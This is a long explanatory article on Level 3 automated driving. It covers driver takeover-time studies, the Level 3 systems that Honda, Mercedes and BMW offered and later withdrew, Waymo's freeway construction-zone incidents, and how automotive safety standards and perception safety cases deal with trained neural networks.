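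Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with average takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. People who test prototypes normally watch the road, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a magazine would take over.

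### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tracked the full sequence of drivers' reactions, using 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator of a German motorway. One group drove manually, another supervised the automation, a third read news articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris on a tablet. The automated car travelled at 120 km/h and issued a takeover request after about five minutes.

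In the most distracted group, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds. Within six to seven seconds, 90% had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and within seven to eight, 90% had switched off the automation. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at a mirror and the speedometer. Drivers who had been steering throughout did not check these immediately either, but the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer.

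A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road passes Regulation 157's attentiveness check, so the car could hand over control after six or seven seconds to someone who doesn't yet know what is behind or beside them.

That driver may still be able to handle a hazard ahead. When a critical event occurred just after the takeover request, drivers of automated cars braked no later than manual drivers and kept at least as much distance. Collisions and near misses were about equally common in both groups. The missing information matters more for a lane change, where the danger comes from behind.

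The Department for Transport study found few mirror checks either. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University analysed the behaviour of 87 people in two simulators. Each person went through eight short automated drives. In two they did nothing, and in the others they watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris on a handheld one, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank or pretended to eat popcorn. The car then prompted them to take over because roadworks lay ahead or a traffic jam had cleared. Participants did not know about the ten-second rule and were told to take control when they felt ready and safe.

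Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 seconds for drivers with no other activity to 5.3 seconds for those using a handheld phone. The slowest takeover, by a driver reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car could have stopped by then.

Some of the fast takeovers were poor. At UCL, only 12% of people playing a game on the handheld phone stopped and put the phone away, while 90% of those reading a magazine put it away. Some drove off with the game still running and glanced back at it. At Loughborough, 83% put the handheld phone away. People at UCL could take control just by touching the wheel or pedals, whereas those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" first. That step may have prompted them to put the phone down, but the sites also used different simulators, and Loughborough had only 24 participants. A direct comparison of the two procedures would be cheap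 and could improve the design of the handover.

### Drowsy drivers

Having something to do can also help drivers stay alert. The Department for Transport describes a 2015 experiment in which 6% of people who watched videos or read on a tablet showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 27% of those who supervised the automation. Kuehn and colleagues mention early results from a follow-up study in which even drivers who had slept enough lost their alertness over long automated drives with no other task.

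Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, tried to rouse people after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving by pairing the warning sound with peppermint scent, released at the same time or three seconds earlier. Technical interruptions left 33 usable takeovers from 18 people, too few to show whether the scent helped. In their review of earlier work, they note that a quick response can come with abrupt braking or a smaller safety margin, so a warning that only makes people respond faster may not make them safer.

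### Does Level 3 ask too much of people?

Critics argue that Level 3 relies on people to return to a task they have stopped paying attention to, which people do badly. When the British government consulted on automated lane keeping, many respondents doubted that ten seconds would be enough for someone busy with another activity to take over. Requiring users to keep their eyes on the road had strong support. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, rejected that requirement, partly because it would leave a self-driving feature with little appeal.

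The takeover studies support the critics' doubts that ten seconds is enough warning. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that it was too short for some of their drivers to take over safely, and the Department for Transport report raises the same concern. But the evidence on drowsiness counts against requiring people to watch the road, since they struggle to supervise for long periods. Such a rule would also remove the main difference between Level 3 and Level 2.

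More warning would help with planned events, when the car could alert the driver a minute ahead. But Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. This approach makes sense for an exit, but it cannot help when a lorry is 150 metres away.

Defenders reply that drivers don't have to take over quickly, because the car keeps driving until they do and stops if they don't. In the German simulator, the car did stop by itself when drivers missed the ten-second limit. But the researchers had programmed it to recognise every situation it couldn't handle, so the experiment tested the drivers and assumed that the car's perception worked. The defence also largely leaves out the seconds just after the handover, when the car has stopped driving and the person may not yet have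 checked the mirrors. Kuehn and colleagues recommend keeping assistance functions active during this period to prevent unnecessary emergency braking or swerving.

Stopping is also risky, especially in a live lane. At 130 km/h, a driver who reacts to a stationary car in 1.15 seconds, as in the regulation's first driver model, and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 172 metres to stop. On a clear, straight road they will see the hazard lights in time, but behind a lorry that swerves out at the last moment they may not. Even so, stopping in the lane is usually better than continuing with a driver who has collapsed and a system that can no longer drive safely.

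Systems limited to 60 km/h are not required to be able to change lanes, so their own lane may be the only place they can stop. Stopping there is fairly safe while a traffic jam lasts, but the end of the jam can trigger the transition demand, as it did in the British trials. If the driver is asleep, the car may continue at 60 km/h for ten seconds and then brake to a halt in about four more, just as the traffic around it returns to motorway speed. The danger depends heavily on how often real drivers fail to respond, and simulator studies cannot establish that rate because their participants know that a request is coming.

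## Which cars have driven at Level 3, and what became of them?

Three carmakers have let customers use Level 3 on motorways: Honda in Japan, Mercedes-Benz in Germany and the United States, and BMW in Germany. Their systems worked mostly in slow traffic. Honda leased out only 100 cars, and Mercedes and BMW both withdrew their systems in 2026. Audi announced a Level 3 system before any of them but never activated it.

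| System | Offered | Top speed | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8 traffic jam pilot | Announced 2017, never enabled | 60 km/h | Motorways with a central barrier |
| Honda Legend, Traffic Jam Pilot | From 2021, 100 leased cars | 50 km/h | Congested Japanese expressways |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 2022 to 2026 | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Motorways |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | 2023 to 2026 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Certain highways in California and Nevada, by day |
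| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 to 2026 | 60 km/h | Motorways with separated carriageways |

### Audi and Honda

In July 2017 Audi presented its A8 saloon with a system meant to take over driving in traffic jams. The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which was then new to series production. Audi sold the car with these sensors but never made the function available to buyers. No international rule yet allowed a carmaker to get approval for a car that steered itself unsupervised, and in spring 2020 Audi confirmed that this generation of the A8 would not get the function. The UN adopted such a rule, Regulation 157, about two months later. It took effect in January 2021, more than three years after the A8 was presented.

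No customer ever drove an Audi A8 at Level 3, although the car sometimes appears in lists of Level 3 cars. Audi has since taken part in published research on neural networks for highway driving. Its American subsidiary still holds a permit to test automated cars in California with a safety driver, according to the California DMV (2026).

Honda was the first company to supply a Level 3 car to customers. Japan's transport ministry approved its system in November 2020, and Honda began leasing 100 Legends equipped with it in March 2021. Drivers could hand over control once congestion had slowed the car below 30 km/h, and had to take it back when traffic sped up past about 50 km/h. The car used five lidars, five radars, two cameras and a detailed map. Honda stopped making the Legend about a year after the leases began.

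Before the launch, Honda's engineers had driven about 1.3 million kilometres on expressways. To match that distance, each of the 100 customers would have had to drive 13,000 kilometres in traffic jams, which would take 520 hours at an average of 25 km/h. The fleet was almost certainly too small and too slow to add much to what Honda had learned from its own tests.

### Mercedes and BMW

Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in the S-Class and the electric EQS in May 2022. The system could drive the car at up to 60 km/h. Besides lidar, radar and cameras, the cars had microphones to pick up sirens and a moisture sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road. These sensors helped the system check whether it was still inside its operational design domain. Steering, braking and power supply each had a backup, because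 a driver watching a film cannot take over at once if one fails.

At the end of 2024, the KBA approved a version for 95 km/h, which worked in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Following another vehicle makes the task easier because the driver ahead will usually brake or swerve for an obstacle such as a pallet, which can alert the car behind. A car alone in its lane at 130 km/h gets no such warning. Even with a vehicle ahead, a late swerve may reveal the pallet at very short range.

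In the United States, Drive Pilot needed permission from individual states. In June 2023, California permitted it on designated highways around the large cities and on Interstate 15 towards Nevada, which had already approved the system (California DMV, 2023). The permit limited the system to daylight and a maximum of 40 mph, and excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Buyers had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that they also paid $2,500 a year and could use the system only where the lane markings were readable.

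BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. Like Drive Pilot, it relied on lidar, radar, cameras and a detailed map, but it also worked in the dark, which Drive Pilot did not do at the time. It worked at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000.

Neither company appears to have published how many customers bought the option.

### Why Mercedes and BMW stopped

In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that the revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller told The Verge, in an interview quoted by Dnistran, that the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers. He expected a far more useful one within two or three years. BMW also left its own system out of the revised 7 Series, due in late April 2026. A BMW spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*,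 which draws on a report in the trade paper Automobilwoche.

The benefit is limited largely because of the operating conditions. A commuter who spends 15 minutes of every working day in motorway traffic slower than 60 km/h spends 55 hours a year in it, assuming 220 working days. After four years, BMW's option would have cost that commuter about €27 for each hour of reading or watching films. Many drivers spend much less time in such traffic, and some of that time is in weather that the system can't handle.

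BMW's replacement is a Level 2 motorway assistant that costs €1,450 in the iX3, about a quarter of the price of the system it replaces. heise expects a similar price in the 7 Series. The assistant works at up to 130 km/h and is useful on most motorway journeys. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but they have to keep watching the road and can't do something else.

Cost also mattered to the carmakers. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* points to the expensive lidar that BMW had to install for a function with so few uses. Lidar is only part of the expense. Mercedes told WardsAuto that the sensors and central computer of its new Level 2 system can be extended to Level 3, and that the main addition would be fully redundant steering, braking and power. Mercedes also found state-by-state certification in the United States complex.

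None of these statements mentions a crash or a missed hazard. The withdrawals were commercial decisions and are not evidence of whether the perception software was safe.

Technical limits probably mattered less directly, by keeping the operating conditions narrow. In Europe, Regulation 157 has allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, but BMW launched at 60 km/h fourteen months later, and Mercedes never exceeded 95 km/h. Dnistran blames regulation for the limits on Drive Pilot in the United States. That may be partly right, though California asks the manufacturer to identify the operational design domain itself when it applies for a permit.

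The regulation's minimum detection range more than triples between 60 and 130 km/h. At the longer range, the system must recognise a stationary car or fallen load that appears less than a third as wide in the camera image, and the carmaker must convince an authority that it can do so reliably. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether they could have met this requirement but judged it too expensive, or could not yet meet it.

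### Test permits, permits for sale and plans

Level 3 permits differ in what they allow, though news reports often describe any of them as an approval. In California, a test permit lets a company test its technology on public roads and limits what it may charge the public, while a deployment permit lets it offer the technology commercially. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested the system and is satisfied that it is safe, and show that it has insurance or a bond of $5 million. Mercedes was the fourth company to receive a deployment permit in California and the first that could sell or lease automated cars to the public.

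A company can hold a deployment permit without selling the product. The California DMV still listed Mercedes as a permit holder on 5 November 2026, ten months after the company confirmed that the new S-Class would not have the system. The listing gave the same limits of 40 mph and daytime driving.

In December 2025, China's industry ministry granted its first product permits for Level 3 cars, one to a model from Changan and one to a model from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC. The Changan may drive itself in congestion at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The permits fall between testing and ordinary sale, because companies named in them operate the cars and a private buyer could not order one and use it at Level 3.

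BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, has permission only to test Level 3 driving. It announced on 2 December 2026 that it may test at up to 120 km/h, and it has put several Denza N9 SUVs on the road to do so, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A BYD executive had said in October that commercial use could come in 2028. Volkswagen also has a Level 3 test permit. Tests at these speeds matter because nearly all Level 3 driving by customers so far has been at 60 km/h or less, but they don't show that an authority would let BYD or Volkswagen sell the system.

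General Motors plans to introduce what it calls "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting on highways with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, which will use lidar, radar and cameras. Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h). Mueller's timeline of two or three years would put its launch in 2028 or 2029. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing the computing and software with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that a driverless Level 4 version of the S-Class is already in road trials in Abu Dhabi.

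Carmakers have missed such dates before; Audi's system was supposed to reach customers in 2018. But if the new plans hold, Level 3 will return as a system for ordinary motorway speeds, and the years of driving in traffic jams will provide limited evidence for it. In a jam at 50 km/h, most objects that matter are close, large and moving in the same direction as the car, whereas at 130 km/h on an open road the software has to find small, stationary objects far ahead.

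### Crashes and distance driven

Very little data on customers' Level 3 driving is public. Honda, Mercedes and BMW do not appear to have published how far their customers drove with the systems switched on, or how many transition demands and minimum risk manoeuvres occurred. Much of this information must exist, since Regulation 157 requires each car to record its transition demands, emergency manoeuvres and minimum risk manoeuvres, but carmakers have no general duty to publish these records. No serious crash seems to have been publicly attributed to any of the three systems.

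California's reporting rules left a similar gap. Companies with a test permit had to report every crash and every "disengagement", meaning a switch from automated to manual driving. Commercial deployment permits required neither, according to an outline of the rules by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million miles for the year to November 2025, but this covers cars with test permits and excludes Mercedes owners' use of Drive Pilot.

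Since 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. It does not require them to report the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft California rules that would require holders of deployment permits to report failures of the driving system every quarter and manufacturers to submit safety cases for review. The state adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Mercedes had already stopped offering Drive Pilot in its new cars by then.

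Even a complete record with no serious crashes would support only a weak conclusion about safety. Suppose, using invented and probably generous figures, that 5,000 cars each drove 2,000 kilometres a year at Level 3 for three years, or 30 million kilometres in total. German motorways see between one and two deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, which gives about 0.05 expected deaths over that distance. A system ten times as dangerous as the average driver would probably still have had no deaths. In slow traffic, where fatal crashes are rarer, the absence of deaths would be even weaker evidence.

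Minor events would be more informative because they are more common. If the carmakers published how often their cars braked hard for no reason, or stopped because a driver had not responded, outsiders could estimate those rates after a few million kilometres. Data on these stops would also help show how often a Level 3 car is left stationary in a live lane.

### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

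The best-documented failures of automated driving on motorways come from a Level 4 system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, it drove 61.5 million miles in California under its deployment permit from 2023 onwards. In November 2025 it began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles.

The problems began the following April in Phoenix, Arizona, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal regulator, NHTSA. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into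 lanes under active construction.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In its report to NHTSA, it said that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception error, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else has made a planning error, which a better detector alone would not fix.

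The software update addressed both errors and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA, puts the return in late July.

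On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The California DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Its statement called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. To return to freeways,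 Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain.

Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, and said it was working with the DMV to resume them. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In earlier disputes it has cited its overall record, which it says shows 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Most of that driving was on ordinary streets, so the figure is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

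Waymo's failures don't show how often a Mercedes or BMW system would fail, because Waymo uses different sensors and software, and its cars drove faster than Drive Pilot was allowed to in California. No one can calculate Waymo's own rate of incursions without knowing how many construction zones its cars handled correctly.

The incidents are relevant to a weakness that any Level 3 system could share. Drive Pilot's permit excluded construction zones, but the car has to detect a construction zone to determine that it is leaving its operational design domain. If it fails to detect the cones, it issues no transition demand. An up-to-date map of planned works would help with closures like those in Phoenix, but not with a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago after a crash.

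Waymo's cars also failed in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. They ran similar software and met similar conditions, so when one car made a mistake, others were likely to repeat it. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they rarely all make the same one. If a carmaker had thousands of identical cars on the road, one badly marked closure could cause many dangerous events in one evening.

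The update did not prevent the November incursions. The original fault may have remained, or the cars may have met a layout of cones and signs that the update did not cover. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published the cause. In either case, whatever tests Waymo ran in June had satisfied the company that its cars were ready to return.

These events became public partly because the cars had no driver on board, and because one company owned them all and had to answer to a regulator. If a private car at Level 3 had driven through the same gap in the cones, its owner might have looked up, steered back out and not reported it.

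## Why do established safety standards not fit a trained network?

Carmakers usually follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), when they argue that their electronics are safe. The standard dates from 2011 and suits software that engineers write line by line, such as the code in a brake controller, but it fits a trained network poorly. Three newer ISO documents deal with parts of the problem, but the developer still has to work out how often a network may overlook an obstacle such as a pallet, and show that the network stays within that limit.

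### What ISO 26262 takes for granted

Under ISO 26262, engineers start by identifying what could go wrong for the car as a whole. They rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure, E1 to E4) and for how hard it is for people to prevent that harm (controllability, C0 to C3). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

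Suppose a fault stops a car from braking for stationary obstacles, and engineers rate it S3 and E4. The rating table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) assigns ASIL B if drivers can easily control the situation (C1) and ASIL D if they can hardly control it (C3). A Level 3 driver who is reading can't prevent the crash, so the same fault can go from ASIL B to ASIL D without any change in the hardware.

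A higher level calls for stricter development, which for software includes tracing requirements to code, inspecting the code and measuring how much of it the tests run. These practices assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and find the lines that do it. They also assume that danger comes from a fault, either in the hardware or in code that departs from its specification.

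Engineers can write only part of a specification for perception. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the specification should define each kind of object and state the detection range, permitted uncertainty and timing for each driving situation. It defines a pedestrian, roughly, as a person on the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Someone pushing a broken-down motorcycle is a borderline case that two people might label differently in the training images. The definition also doesn't describe which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. The training images have to supply that, so any gap in them is also an undocumented gap in the specification.

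Tracing requirements to code is harder still. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, held monthly workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. They single out code inspection and code coverage, which the standard's software part prescribes. Inspectors can find no fault in the code that runs a network and still not learn whether it recognises pallets, because the behaviour lies in the weights. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, suggest linking individual units of the network to recognisable features of the scene instead, but they achieved this only partly in their case study.

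The assumption about faults also fails, since a network can mistake a pallet for a shadow without any fault in the chips or the code. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the standard's next edition, expressly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

### One test or a trillion

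Code coverage is an established measure that transfers badly to a trained network. A strict version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that brakes the car if an obstacle is ahead and the gap is closing, three tests are enough. In the first, both conditions are true and the car brakes. In the second, only the obstacle condition is false, in the third, only the gap condition is false, and in both the car does not brake.

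Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to neural networks. The result depends on the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. If that function is the arctangent, a smooth curve, the code contains no "if", so one test image runs all of it. The network then counts as fully tested, even if it gets the next image wrong.

Many image networks use another function, ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore contains a branch, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches. A small network of 40 units allows up to about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 13 days. A network of 240 units, which is still tiny for perception, allows up to a 73-digit number of combinations.

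Cheng and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that MC/DC is intractable for ReLU networks. MC/DC requires each branch to go both ways, but it does not require every combination of branches. Forty units have only 80 outcomes to cover, and a modest set of images might produce nearly all of them. The number of cases grows exponentially under a stricter measure, which requires covering every path through the code.

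Even with this correction, code coverage doesn't show that a network has been tested adequately. A set of images can switch every unit on and off without including a single pallet. Coverage also depends on how a programmer wrote the function. If the code computes ReLU as the larger of z and zero, with no branch, one image is again enough for full coverage, even though the network would make the same mistakes on the road with either version of the code.

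### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. The scope of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, often shortened to SOTIF, includes hazards that arise because a specification is incomplete or a system performs too poorly, at automation levels 1 to 5. A network that overlooks a pallet in low sun is a clear example. Engineers call the network's weakness the insufficiency and the low sun the triggering condition.

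Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how one hazard can be rated differently under the two standards. Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway and offers the function. Under ISO 26262 they rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. This gives QM (quality management), so the analysis adds no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability call for a further assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and drivers could not always prevent it.

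That assessment needs a criterion for acceptable risk. ISO 21448 offers several principles for choosing one, for example that the system should be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The developer picks the criterion, turns it into targets for different kinds of situation, and gathers evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

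The standard has an annex section on machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists among the relevant documents. But according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither the standard nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

### The documents on AI and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the first of these documents to deal mainly with AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard, and it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components. To follow it, developers must set safety requirements for the AI system, use a dataset whose contents they can justify, test both the model and the system around it, and analyze the errors that remain. It also covers monitoring on the road and new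 approval after retraining.

The developer has to combine this evidence into an assurance argument for the particular project. The document does not cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, so the developer must bring those results from work under the other standards. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for "detailed requirements" on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Leaving them out is defensible, because a fixed miss rate that suited a parking camera would make no sense at 130 km/h. However, two companies can then follow the document and end up with very different thresholds.

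ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It calls for a safety case, criteria for acceptable risk, evidence from design and testing, and monitoring after sale. Much of its practical guidance appears as "example solutions" in non-binding annexes, including one on setting a numerical risk limit and another on calculating collision rates. A further annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document exempts systems that were on the road or in development before it was published in April 2025, including Mercedes' Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3.

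All four documents were under revision by December 2026.

| Document | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Third edition in draft; twelve-week ballot on Part 8 from 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Working draft since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Revision registered in December 2025 |

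The new ISO 26262 will not close the gap if its scope stays as drafted, because the draft of Part 6, on software, excludes nominal performance just as Part 8 does. ISO registered a new series of full standards on AI in October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are to give details for methods such as machine learning. The German standards body DIN lists two technical reports that began in June 2026. One of them, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, might eventually help developers choose what to measure.

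None of these documents is itself an approval rule, and authorities have their own ways of judging a Level 3 car.

### From a safe car to a detector's miss rate

A safety case has to connect measurements on a network to a claim about crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate the gap between the two with sample claims from an earlier safety case template. The top-level claim is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim at the bottom level is that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the network's accuracy affects the crash rate.

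Figures chosen without that connection can contradict each other. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the software that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classified the road five times a second, the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the second allows one. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, but the example target for the whole function is one undesired event per million kilometres. The developer would therefore have to show that no more than one error in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to estimate the resulting risk in tests and tighten the requirements until the risk meets the target.

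Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car supplier Denso, work out the connection in advance. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides this limit among hazardous situations, with a remainder for situations that the analysis missed. For each situation, the contribution to the crash probability is a product:

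P(situation) × P(dangerous series of errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The developer can further split the middle term by conditions that affect only perception, such as spray or a crowded scene, and then trace it to errors in single frames.

In one case study, the hazard is a stopped car ahead in city traffic. The automated car drives at up to 40 km/h and detects vehicles ten times a second with PointPillars, a network that processes lidar data. It should start braking gently, at 2.01 m/s², about 35 metres before the stopped car. If the network then stops detecting that car, the software may treat the road as clear and accelerate.

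The researchers used physics and simulation to find how long such a lapse can last without causing a collision. In the worst case, the limit is 0.48 seconds. The lapse begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the automated car has slowed to about 29 km/h. The automated car then accelerates at 3.02 m/s² and reaches 34 km/h by the end of the lapse. It has about 15.5 metres left and needs 15.4 metres to stop with emergency braking of 2.86 m/s².

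At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking a car through nine consecutive missed frames before these five begin, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. An approach from 40 km/h lasts up to 55 frames. To control the hazard, the network must therefore very rarely miss the car in 14 or more of 55 frames.

The researchers measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from in and around Karlsruhe. In ordinary scenes the network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. In crowded scenes it missed 4.5%, but they had only 67 such frames. After an allowance for sampling error, the upper limits were 6.7% and 11.0%. Assuming that misses are independent, the binomial formula then gives the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

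Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

This comes to about 1 in 87,000 approaches for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The researchers cautiously assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every approach with 14 misses ends in a crash.

The case study's final upper limit on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving, which amounts to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The study was meant to demonstrate the method, not to certify the detector. But a safety case should convert such figures into kilometres or hours before anyone judges them, because they can look tiny when stated per tenth of a second.

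Although the network did slightly better in crowded scenes, they contribute almost 90% of the limit because the sample is so small, only about 3.5% of the data. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same miss rate, the limit would fall to about a ninth of its current value without any change to the network. The 11.0% figure is also too low, because the network missed only three crowded frames and the approximation is poor for such small counts. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 15%.

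For a Level 3 car on a motorway, the developer would have to repeat all this with higher speeds, longer ranges, spray and pallets on the road. The tracker's memory would help less, because it can bridge gaps in the detection of a pallet only after the network has first detected it.

### Why an average hides the danger

Detectors usually come with a recall figure, the share of real objects that they report. Suppose two detectors are each tested on ten approaches to a stopped car, with 50 frames per approach. Each misses the car in 25 of the 500 frames, so both have a recall of 95%.

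The first detector misses two or three frames in each approach, never two in a row. The tracker bridges each gap and the car brakes normally every time. The second detector misses no frames in nine approaches but misses the first 25 frames of the tenth. In those two and a half seconds, the automated car travels 90 metres at 130 km/h. If the stopped car came into range at 150 metres, the automated car first detects it at 60 metres. Even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 67 km/h.

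Recall also gives the same weight to a missed car in the next lane 80 metres behind as to one directly ahead. ISCaP's measurements correct this by counting only the errors that matter for a particular hazard. But the case study assumes that misses are independent, which brings back the problem of consecutive misses.

Under that assumption, small improvements in the miss rate greatly reduce the predicted crash rate. If the network missed 3.5% of frames in every kind of scene, the binomial formula would give only about one crash per 100 million kilometres, which is not believable. Suppose one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind that the network never recognises, perhaps an oddly shaped trailer. The average miss rate would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the automated car would again crash once every 5,000 kilometres.

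Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence suits typical cars, but that a network that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They suggest a separate formula for unusual cars. The developer would then need to know how common those cars are, but they are the ones least likely to appear in the test data. ISCaP makes the independence assumption explicit so that a reviewer can challenge it, which a recall figure alone does not.

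### End-to-end driving

ISCaP depends on an output that someone can mark right or wrong, such as a detector's list of objects, which can be checked for the stopped car. An end-to-end network that turns camera images into a path may produce no such list. Without one, engineers can still describe the hazard and calculate how long braking may lapse, but they can't count the frames in which the network missed the car.

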